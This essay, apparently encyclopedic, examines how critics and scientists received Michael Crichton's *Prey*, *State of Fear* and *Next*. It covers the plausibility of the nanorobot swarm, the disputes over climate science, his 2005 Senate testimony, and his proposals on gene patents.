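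Crichton could have agreed with that description of Xymos, a failing company whose work Jack finds "jerry-built, half-baked, concocted in a hurry". The guidelines were also voluntary, and a desperate company is the most likely to ignore them. C. Christopher Hook, a physician and bioethicist, thought they would have prevented the fictional disaster. In *Let Us Prey* (2003), his review of the novel for Christianity Today, he noted that no law required compliance and wanted governments to make it a condition of research funds and patents.

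### Could the swarm exist?

In his January 2003 critique, Phoenix tried to show that the swarm was impossible. He had already replaced a harsher version, keeping its facts but retracting "the style".

Some of the problems are with size. Crichton describes a robot one ten-billionth of an inch long. Phoenix said this was the size of a single atom, but it is only about a fortieth of the width of a hydrogen atom. In promoting the book, Crichton gave a more sensible figure of about 100 nanometers, but robots of that size would still be too big for one subplot, in which they get inside a synapse, the junction between nerve cells, where the gap is only about 20 nanometers wide.

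The physicist Freeman Dyson, who reviewed the novel for The New York Review of Books in February 2003, worked out how fast such robots could fly. The smaller a flier is, the more the air's stickiness slows it down, and its top speed is roughly proportional to its length. Julia's robots are small enough to pass through the capillaries of the lungs, so for them flying through air would be like swimming through molasses. Dyson estimated a top speed of a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail", yet in the novel the swarm keeps up with Jack as he runs. He also calculated that sunlight couldn't power the robots, even if they used all the light that hit them.

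#### How the swarm learns

Phoenix's best objection concerns evolution. In the novel, the more effective robots survive to reproduce and the others die. This only works if the survivors pass on whatever made them effective. A bacterium does so by copying its genes when it divides, but Crichton's robots don't build their successors. Assemblers attached to bacteria build them from chemicals the bacteria make. A robot that had developed a better way of hunting would therefore need a way to send its program back to the assemblers, or they would go on making the old model. Phoenix thought this would take a new set of molecular machinery, which Xymos would have had to invent within weeks, after failing at the simpler task of keeping the swarm together in a breeze.

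Specialists disagreed about whether a swarm could learn without evolving. In *Crichton's "Prey"*, posted to a mailing list for people who build computer models of swarms, Steve Railsback (2005) doubted that a population of simple organisms could learn except through birth, death and selection. Michael North (2005) replied that independent agents can learn by interacting with changing neighbors, as people in societies do. North's reply helps Crichton a little, because his robots also carry software for learning from experience. But it doesn't explain how they quickly learn enough about human bodies and minds to control people, which Phoenix and Hook both found unbelievable.

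The robots also need gallium and arsenic for their electronics. Phoenix pointed out that the human body has no supply of these elements and a desert has little. Without them, the swarm couldn't reproduce inside the people it infects.

#### The charge against the introduction

Phoenix objected to these errors, though they are acceptable in a thriller, because the introduction to *Prey* looked like a serious warning. Crichton had defended *Jurassic Park* as a fantasy, but he ends this introduction by saying that if someone creates evolving organisms before anyone regulates them, the consequences are hard to anticipate, and "That is the subject of the present novel." Phoenix concluded that Crichton wanted readers to think the events of the story "could actually happen as described!"

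Phoenix overstated this. Crichton warned about self-reproducing technology in general and didn't say that this particular swarm could exist. But he invited readers to connect the two, and few of them could have told which parts of the science were false. Phoenix accepted that nanotechnology had real risks, and he complained more reasonably that readers would learn nothing about them from *Prey*. Hook, who was sympathetic to Crichton's concern, similarly thought the bad science had led many people in nanotechnology to dismiss the book along with its legitimate worries.

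### Dyson's view

Dyson thought the novel's technical mistakes didn't matter in the end. He found Julia believable as a capable, well-meaning woman who gambles on a risky technology because she can't face the failure of her company and career. He compared *Prey* with Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), in which radiation from a nuclear war slowly kills everyone on Earth. Shute got almost all the details wrong, Dyson wrote, but he made people understand that nuclear war means death. Dyson considered *Prey* a lesser book with "an equally important message", that "biological knowledge irresponsibly applied means death."

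Dyson's comparison with Shute is weaker than he made it sound. Hydrogen bombs existed when Shute wrote, so his readers could be right to fear them even if they were wrong about fallout. The danger in *Prey* was still hypothetical, and Dyson didn't argue for it. He wrote that he would "assume that the basic message of *Prey* is true" and then discussed what to do. He also changed the message by saying the danger lay in the growth of biological knowledge rather than in any particular gadget, such as a nanorobot.

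Dyson did not oppose technology. Most of his review retells his debate with Joy at Davos in 2001, where he argued for scientific freedom. His main example was gene splicing. He wrote that in 1975 the biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a halt to all such experiments. Biologists around the world stopped for ten months while they worked out rules, which forbade the most dangerous experiments and required containment for others. Dyson said that no serious health hazard had followed in twenty-five years.

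In 1993 Crichton wished that scientists themselves would exercise caution, and according to Dyson, biologists had done so eighteen years earlier. Like NASA's quarantine, this is evidence against the introduction's pessimism. Dyson also gave an example on the other side, the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but went on developing them until 1991.

### What Crichton said about the book

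Crichton doesn't seem to have replied to these reviewers. His publisher's interview and an article he wrote for *Parade* magazine both appeared in November 2002, before the reviews, but touch on some of the same complaints.

The interviewer compared *Prey* to *Frankenstein* and asked whether a writer with Crichton's scientific background had a moral obligation to take the humanist's side against the scientist's. Crichton said no, because the problem was "to be able to deal with both sides at once." In the same interview he said there was "no going back" from science and that it was too important to leave to scientists. He listed hip replacements, drug pumps, vaccines and cell phones as technologies that had already changed what it means to be human, and recalled that one woman in six had once died in childbirth. He also said that the creators of technology were becoming more concerned about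 its effects, and that younger people would be "up to the challenge" of self-reproducing machines. Someone who opposed innovation wouldn't say these things, and they are much more hopeful than his introduction.

In the *Parade* article, excerpted on the *Prey* page of his official site, Crichton called nanotechnology's potential benefits "spectacular". Tiny robots might clear arteries and deliver drugs to single cancer cells. People might walk through walls made of particle clouds, or move house on the backs of millions of nanomachines "creeping across the lawn". He was repeating other people's predictions, and three years earlier he had mocked similar promises as boosterism. The list is also not representative of the whole article. Hal Finney read it the day it came out and, in *Michael Crichton's deadly nanotech novel Prey* (2002), found it only "slightly more balanced" than the novel,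 with many mentions of the dangers.

The most awkward remark in the interview is Crichton's complaint about people who "scare the public with absurd risks", because Phoenix accused him of doing this two months later. Crichton could have answered that Drexler and Joy, who knew the technology, were frightened too. That would defend the novel's general warning but not its swarm, which is the part readers remember. Two years later, in *Let's Stop Scaring Ourselves*, Crichton (2004) wrote that so many fears had proved false or exaggerated that he ignored most of the frightening things he read. He would have had trouble explaining why readers shouldn't ignore the warning in *Prey* too.

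### Public debate and opinion

By 2004 Drexler regretted the phrase "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues. He accepted that physical law didn't forbid such machines. But he and Phoenix had argued in a recent paper that factories which don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. Drexler thought the chief danger was deliberate misuse of nanotechnology rather than accidents.

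Drexler didn't mention Crichton in the article. He was partly responsible himself, having described the disaster in 1986 because he feared people would be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the risks. Crichton's complaint about boosterism is similar.

Officials worried about *Prey*. In *Let Us Prey*, the historian Patrick McCray recalls that people at meetings on nanotechnology and society in about 2005 and 2006 regularly discussed what a film version, which Fox never made, might do to public opinion. McCray thinks the book indirectly encouraged research on the social effects of new technologies, though he says it would be an overstatement to credit it with starting a national effort. His father picked up *Prey* on a visit and afterwards described nanotechnology as tiny machines that "might take over".

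There is little survey evidence that many people reacted this way. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published the results of a telephone survey of 1,536 American adults. Barbara Flagg's *Nanotechnology and the Public* (2005) reports that 8 percent had read or talked about *Prey*, and that this made no significant difference to how they weighed the technology's risks against its benefits. McCray, however, cites the same survey as showing that the novel made people more positive. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) adds that about 70 percent of those surveyed were hopeful. Asked which of five risks was most important to avoid, 32 percent chose loss of privacy. Only 12 percent chose the uncontrolled spread of self-copying robots, fewer than chose any other risk.

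The survey could easily have missed a small effect, though a panic should have shown up. The eight percent of the sample who had come across the book were only about 120 people, and nobody had asked them what they thought beforehand. There is also little evidence that *Prey* made readers curious about the real science, as *Jurassic Park* seems to have done. Flagg reports that when Joachim Schummer studied which books Amazon customers bought together, he found no direct link between *Prey* and any non-fiction book.

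In *Michael Crichton's Unheeded Warning of Biotechnology Catastrophe*, a recent essay for the Brownstone Institute, Bruce Davidson praises the novel's prediction about self-deluded recklessness and says that Covid vaccines have fulfilled it. He calls the vaccines self-replicating, though the ones most people received don't copy themselves. Davidson admires the introduction that Reason's reviewer disliked, but neither writer mentions Crichton's statement that unpredictability is no argument for inaction.

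## State of Fear, Next and the charge that he attacked experts

In *State of Fear*, published in December 2004, the villains are environmental activists who plan to break up polar ice and set off a tsunami to make the public fear global warming. They don't mind if people die. John Kenner, a professor on leave from MIT, hunts them down and lectures his companions on climate science, with graphs and footnotes. Another character blames a "politico-legal-media complex", in which politicians need fear to control people, lawyers to bring lawsuits and the media to hold an audience. He calls universities "factories of fear" because they supply the new worries.

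In *Michael Crichton and Global Warming*, Sandalow (2005) found the plot notable mainly for its "nuttiness", but thought the book raised an interesting question about how people learn about the climate. Critics who had accused Crichton of inventing dangers now complained that he was denying a real one and teaching readers to ignore the people who knew most about it.

### Consensus and science

Crichton had set out the argument behind the novel almost two years earlier in *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003), a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He said that as a child he had thought science "the best and greatest hope for mankind", and that it had largely fulfilled that hope. But he worried about what happened when scientists tried to influence policy. One of his examples was nuclear winter, the 1983 prediction that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. Crichton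 said the scientists behind it had guessed at numbers nobody could know, then promoted the result in a Sunday supplement and at a conference before the scientific papers came out. He thought the same thing was happening with global warming.

People still quote the lecture for its attack on consensus. "If it's consensus, it isn't science," Crichton said. "If it's science, it isn't consensus." He argued that science needs only one investigator who happens to be right and whose results other people can reproduce. He reminded his audience that doctors had spent more than a century resisting the evidence that childbed fever was contagious, and that geologists had sneered at continental drift for fifty years.

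Crichton was right that agreement among scientists doesn't prove anything, but he chose cases in which the majority was wrong and left out the lone dissenters who were wrong. Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'* objects that he never defined consensus. History News Network's *More Crichton Out Loud* (2004) gives a better answer, that he confused the false claim that a consensus proves something true with the generally correct claim that a consensus usually indicates where the best science is. In the comments, the historian Oscar Chamberlain added that officials who aren't scientists can find out what most climatologists think but have no way of picking out the next Galileo.

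The lecture gives reason to doubt Crichton's own judgment. He called the government's case against second-hand smoke "openly fraudulent science" and said larger studies had failed to confirm any link with disease. In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease in nonsmokers.

He ended the lecture by proposing an independent research institute that would pool money from industry, government and charities, so that investigators wouldn't know who was paying them. Several teams would work on each question, and the people who gathered the data often wouldn't be the ones who analyzed it. Even the History News Network post that called the lecture dishonest said this was worth considering. Someone hostile to the scientific method would have no reason to want it applied more strictly.

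### Three disputed points

In *The Case for Skepticism on Global Warming*, a speech at the National Press Club in Washington, Crichton (2005) focused on the climate itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had projected that the planet would warm by about 1.5 to 6 degrees Celsius by 2100. Crichton called this a 400 percent uncertainty. He argued that if a builder said a house would cost somewhere between $1.5 million and $6 million, you would find another builder.

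Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA's Goddard Institute, had already answered this in December 2004 on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. Most of the range in projected warming came from different assumptions about how much greenhouse gas people would emit. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the models of the time projected about 3 degrees of warming, with a range of 2.5 to 4. Schmidt also noted that Crichton, in his message at the end of the novel, forecast about 0.8 degrees of warming for the century and claimed that his guess was as good as the models'.

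Crichton also thought heat from cities had distorted the temperature record. Many cities are seven or eight degrees warmer than the countryside around them, and the IPCC had allowed only six hundredths of a degree for this. But city heat affects the trend only if the gap between city and countryside grows, and researchers correct for that growth. Schmidt cited a recent test of those corrections. Wind disperses a city's extra heat, so if cities were still distorting the record, it should show more warming in calm weather than in windy. The two trends were almost the same. The oceans, which have no cities, were also warming.

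In the novel, a character says that James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 testimony to Congress made global warming a public issue, overestimated the warming by 300 percent. Schmidt explained that Hansen had published three projections for different levels of emissions and had told Congress that the middle one was the most likely. The warming that followed was close to it. The 300 percent figure came from Patrick Michaels, a climate skeptic who in 1998 showed Congress the highest projection with the other two deleted. Notes from the Road's *Science versus Pseudoscience* extends the comparison to 2017. Measured warming was a little below Hansen's middle projection, which had assumed more greenhouse gas than people emitted. The two match after an adjustment for that difference.

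In 2021 the IPCC said that human activity had unequivocally warmed the planet. The world has already warmed by more than half the amount Crichton guessed for the whole century.

Crichton also made Ian Malcolm's mistake about unpredictable systems. He told the Caltech audience that nobody believes a weather forecast twelve hours ahead, so nobody should believe one a hundred years ahead. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied in *Michael Crichton’s State of Confusion II* (mike, 2004) that this confuses weather with climate.

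#### Crichton on his critics

In the summer of 2005 Crichton discussed the reception of *State of Fear* with the writer Ken Wilber in a telephone conversation published by Integral Life. He said that nobody wanted to talk about the science, and that nobody had offered to take him through it and correct what he didn't understand. Instead, he said, people called him "a paid flack of the oil industry". He later told a Senate committee that nobody had ever paid him for his views or offered to.

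If that was so, the accusation was unjust. But Schmidt had done what Crichton was asking for. Crichton visited Schmidt's laboratory while researching the novel and discussed some of these questions with him and his colleagues, and Schmidt published a point-by-point reply in the month the book came out. Schmidt also had "some sympathy" with the complaint that campaigners exaggerate. Crichton was poorly placed to object when people questioned his motives, because he had written a novel in which environmentalists invent disasters to raise money.

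### The Senate hearing

Scientists would not have needed to answer most thrillers. *Bad Fiction, Worse Science*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts *State of Fear* with *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about sudden climate change that hardly anyone presented as serious science. Crichton, however, spoke at a Washington think tank and appeared on national television as though he were an authority. In September 2005 he testified before the Senate environment committee, whose chairman, James Inhofe, had called global warming a hoax.

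*The Role of Science in Environmental Policy Making* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2007) is the official record of the hearing. Inhofe said he had tried to make *State of Fear* required reading and described its footnotes as "incontrovertibly scientific". Hillary Clinton replied that the book was a work of fiction even with footnotes.

Crichton talked mainly about how scientists check their research. He described meeting a doctor, almost in tears, on a flight from Germany. The doctor had been chatting with a stranger at the airport when they discovered that they were on separate teams testing the same drug. The teams weren't allowed any contact, so the conversation might invalidate a study that had cost millions. Crichton said climate science was much less strict, since the same team could plan a study, carry it out and analyze the results.

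His main example was Mann's "hockey stick", a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years that stays fairly level until a sharp rise in the twentieth century. Two Canadians from outside climate science, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, had reported errors in it. Crichton said that Mann's team had obstructed them. Richard Benedick, who had negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, answered that the data were public and that other scientists had reproduced the result. Crichton wasn't satisfied, because Mann or someone who had published with him had helped write every one of those studies.

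In a small field, that rule would exclude many of the people competent to do the work. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council accepted some of the statistical criticism but found that it made little difference to the result. The committee had high confidence in the graph for the last four hundred years and less for earlier centuries. Crichton had a stronger case when he asked scientists to post their data and methods when they publish, which many journals and funding agencies now require.

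The drug-trial standard is hard to apply to climate science. David Sandalow, who had reviewed the novel in January and also testified at the hearing, pointed out that there is only one Earth, so nobody can run a double-blind trial on it. Crichton told the senators that "a prediction is never a fact" and that climate models were no use for making policy. But waiting is also a policy, and it relies on a prediction that waiting will be safe. Benedick's treaty is a good counterexample to Crichton's claim about models. Governments agreed to restrict ozone-damaging chemicals while the models were still changing, and the damage turned out to be worse than the models had predicted.

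Crichton said that nobody should take his remarks to mean that climate change wasn't serious. He also said that only government could set standards for the information it uses, though in 1993 he had "no hope" that government could watch over biotechnology.

Crichton afterwards compared the hearing to "a Stalinist show trial", complaining that the senators made their statements and left. Several did leave early, some for meetings about Hurricane Katrina. Otherwise the comparison is silly, since the chairman was an admirer and another senator thanked Crichton for entertaining him on flights.

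#### Holdren's rebuke

In *'Jurassic' Author Suggests Natural Timeline for Global Warming*, a Harvard Crimson article from February 2005, Brouder quotes John Holdren, a professor of environmental policy at Harvard. Judging from excerpts of *State of Fear*, Holdren said that Crichton had "an extremely superficial acquaintance with climate science". Holdren's colleague James McCarthy was surprised that Crichton imagined he could understand the subject better in his spare time than hundreds of people who worked on it full-time.

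Holdren was harsher at the 2008 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *Crichton's Climate Science Fiction*, Mirsky reports Holdren's account of the Senate hearing, in which Senator Feinstein asked Crichton whether his understanding was superior to that of the National Academy of Sciences and Crichton "happily answered yes". Holdren called this a "colossal combination of arrogance and ignorance".

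The exchange isn't in the official record. Feinstein wasn't on the committee, and the record doesn't list her as present. Crichton did say that he didn't "necessarily share" other people's confidence in the Academy on this subject, because it had become so politicized. Sandalow challenged him on the spot for questioning the Academy's objectivity while relying on his own. Holdren was complaining that outsiders face no penalty for getting things wrong. He was right that Crichton preferred his own reading to the Academy's, but he got the story itself wrong.

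### Crowley's essay

The political journalist Michael Crowley made the broadest attack in *Jurassic President*, published in The New Republic in March 2006. He argued that Crichton had spent his career promoting one idea, that experts are "spectacularly corrupt and spectacularly wrong". In the early thrillers, the experts were scientists who couldn't control what they had made. In *Airframe* (1996) they were journalists, and by *State of Fear* they included almost everybody with a credential. Crowley thought these books had prepared Americans for George W. Bush's administration, which he accused of trampling on the opinions of its own scientists. Bush had read *State of Fear* and spent an hour with Crichton in January 2005. According to a book by Fred Barnes, they were "in near-total agreement".

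Crowley gave little evidence for this influence. In 2001, Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, so the novel can only have confirmed what he already thought. Crichton told Crowley that he saw no difference between the parties and that anyone the president invites to meet him should go.

The charge that Crichton attacked experts also doesn't fit his stories very well, because their heroes are usually experts. In *Westworld* a supervisor recognizes the danger, in *Jurassic Park* a paleontologist helps the children survive, and in *Prey* a programmer destroys the swarm. Kenner, in *State of Fear*, is the most extreme example of an expert hero. Harvard Magazine's *Overheated Rhetoric* (2005) lists his tenured post at MIT, his Caltech doctorate at 20 and the Harvard law degree he finished in two years. Crichton seems to have distrusted experts who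 were sure of themselves and agreed with one another, though Kenner is as sure of himself as any of the characters.

Someone can distrust experts without being hostile to science. Scientists check one another's work because experts make mistakes, and Crichton wanted more of this checking. In his written answers to the Senate committee, he said he shared with other Americans "a healthy skepticism toward experts of all sorts" and thought being an outsider made his observations useful. But he could sincerely admire the methods of science and still harm it. Hardly anyone can check climate research personally, so a reader who learns from Crichton that consensus is a warning sign has no obvious way to tell a good dissenter from a bad one, and may end up believing whichever he likes.

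#### Fear and caution

Crowley found it odd that a man who had made tens of millions of dollars by scaring people about viruses and nanotechnology was now denouncing scaremongering. For *Prey* and *State of Fear*, Crichton could not convincingly have replied that people know a thriller is fiction, because *Prey* opens with a non-fiction warning and *State of Fear* includes graphs. *State of Fear* is also a scare story about environmentalists, lawyers and universities.

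In *State of Fear*, as in the early novels, people overestimate how well they understand a complicated system. In *Prey* Crichton called unpredictability an argument for caution, but at the Press Club he treated it as a reason to put off cutting emissions. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, however, is just the kind of experiment on a poorly understood system that he had warned about.

Crichton's best answer was about cost. He told Wilber that if global warming wasn't a real problem, or if new technology was going to solve it anyway, spending money on it instead of on hungry people would be "a terrible, terrible, terrible thing". This is a serious point, and it also applies to the caution he recommended in *Prey*. But it depends on how likely the danger is, which he had got wrong.

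Crichton's hope that technology would solve the problem is hard to reconcile with the charge that he opposed technology. At the Press Club, he asked whether anyone really believed that people would still be burning fossil fuels in a hundred years, and he listed inventions that Theodore Roosevelt could not have imagined in 1900. He had once called this kind of promise boosterism.

### *Next* and the ownership of genes

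Crichton's novel *Next*, about the biotechnology business, came out in November 2006. One minor character, Mick Crowley, is a political columnist on trial for sexually abusing a small child. The Independent noted that the character had gone to Yale, as the real Crowley had. Crowley responded the next month in "Cock and Bull", an article in The New Republic. He accused Crichton of using an old trick, giving a character a physical trait so embarrassing that the person he is based on won't want to sue. Crowley admitted to "mixed feelings" about appearing in the novel, but he thought Crichton was ashamed of what he had done.

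This was a spiteful way to treat a critic. It doesn't affect whether Crichton was right about the climate or experts, but it weakens his complaint that his opponents attacked him personally instead of discussing the evidence. In the Caltech lecture he had condemned the "vicious ad hominem attacks" on Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician who had written a skeptical book about environmentalism.

The main plot of *Next* reveals more about his attitude to science. A university sells a man's unusually valuable cells to a company, which then claims the right to take more from his daughter and grandson. The book also has a talking parrot with human genes and a boy who is part chimpanzee, and Crichton makes both likable. The greater threat in *Next* comes from people with patents and contracts, rather than from engineered animals that eat people, as in *Jurassic Park*.

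In an author's note, Crichton made five recommendations. He wanted an end to patents on genes, clear rules for the use of human tissue, and laws to make data from gene testing public. He also wanted Congress to repeal the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities own and license inventions from government-funded research. Finally, he opposed bans on research. He agreed that scientists shouldn't pursue certain lines of work, at least for now, but thought bans were impossible to enforce.

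These proposals are about who owns research and who gets to see it. They offer remedies, which Crichton had lacked in 1993, for the secrecy and profit in genetics that he had complained about in the introduction to *Jurassic Park*. They are also consistent with what he had told the Senate committee, that the results of publicly funded research should belong to the American people.

Crichton developed the first recommendation in "Patenting Life", an article for The New York Times in February 2007. He argued that gene patents slowed research and let their owners charge what they liked, so a breast cancer test that could have cost $1,000 cost $3,000. He opened by warning readers that they, or someone they loved, might die because of a gene patent, though he had recently complained about the use of fear. Defenders of gene patents replied that companies wouldn't pay for the research without them,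 and that patent owners must publish their discoveries.

In 2013, five years after Crichton's death, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in a case about the same breast cancer test. It held that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene just by isolating it, though companies may still patent some DNA they make in the laboratory. Rival laboratories began offering cheaper tests almost at once.
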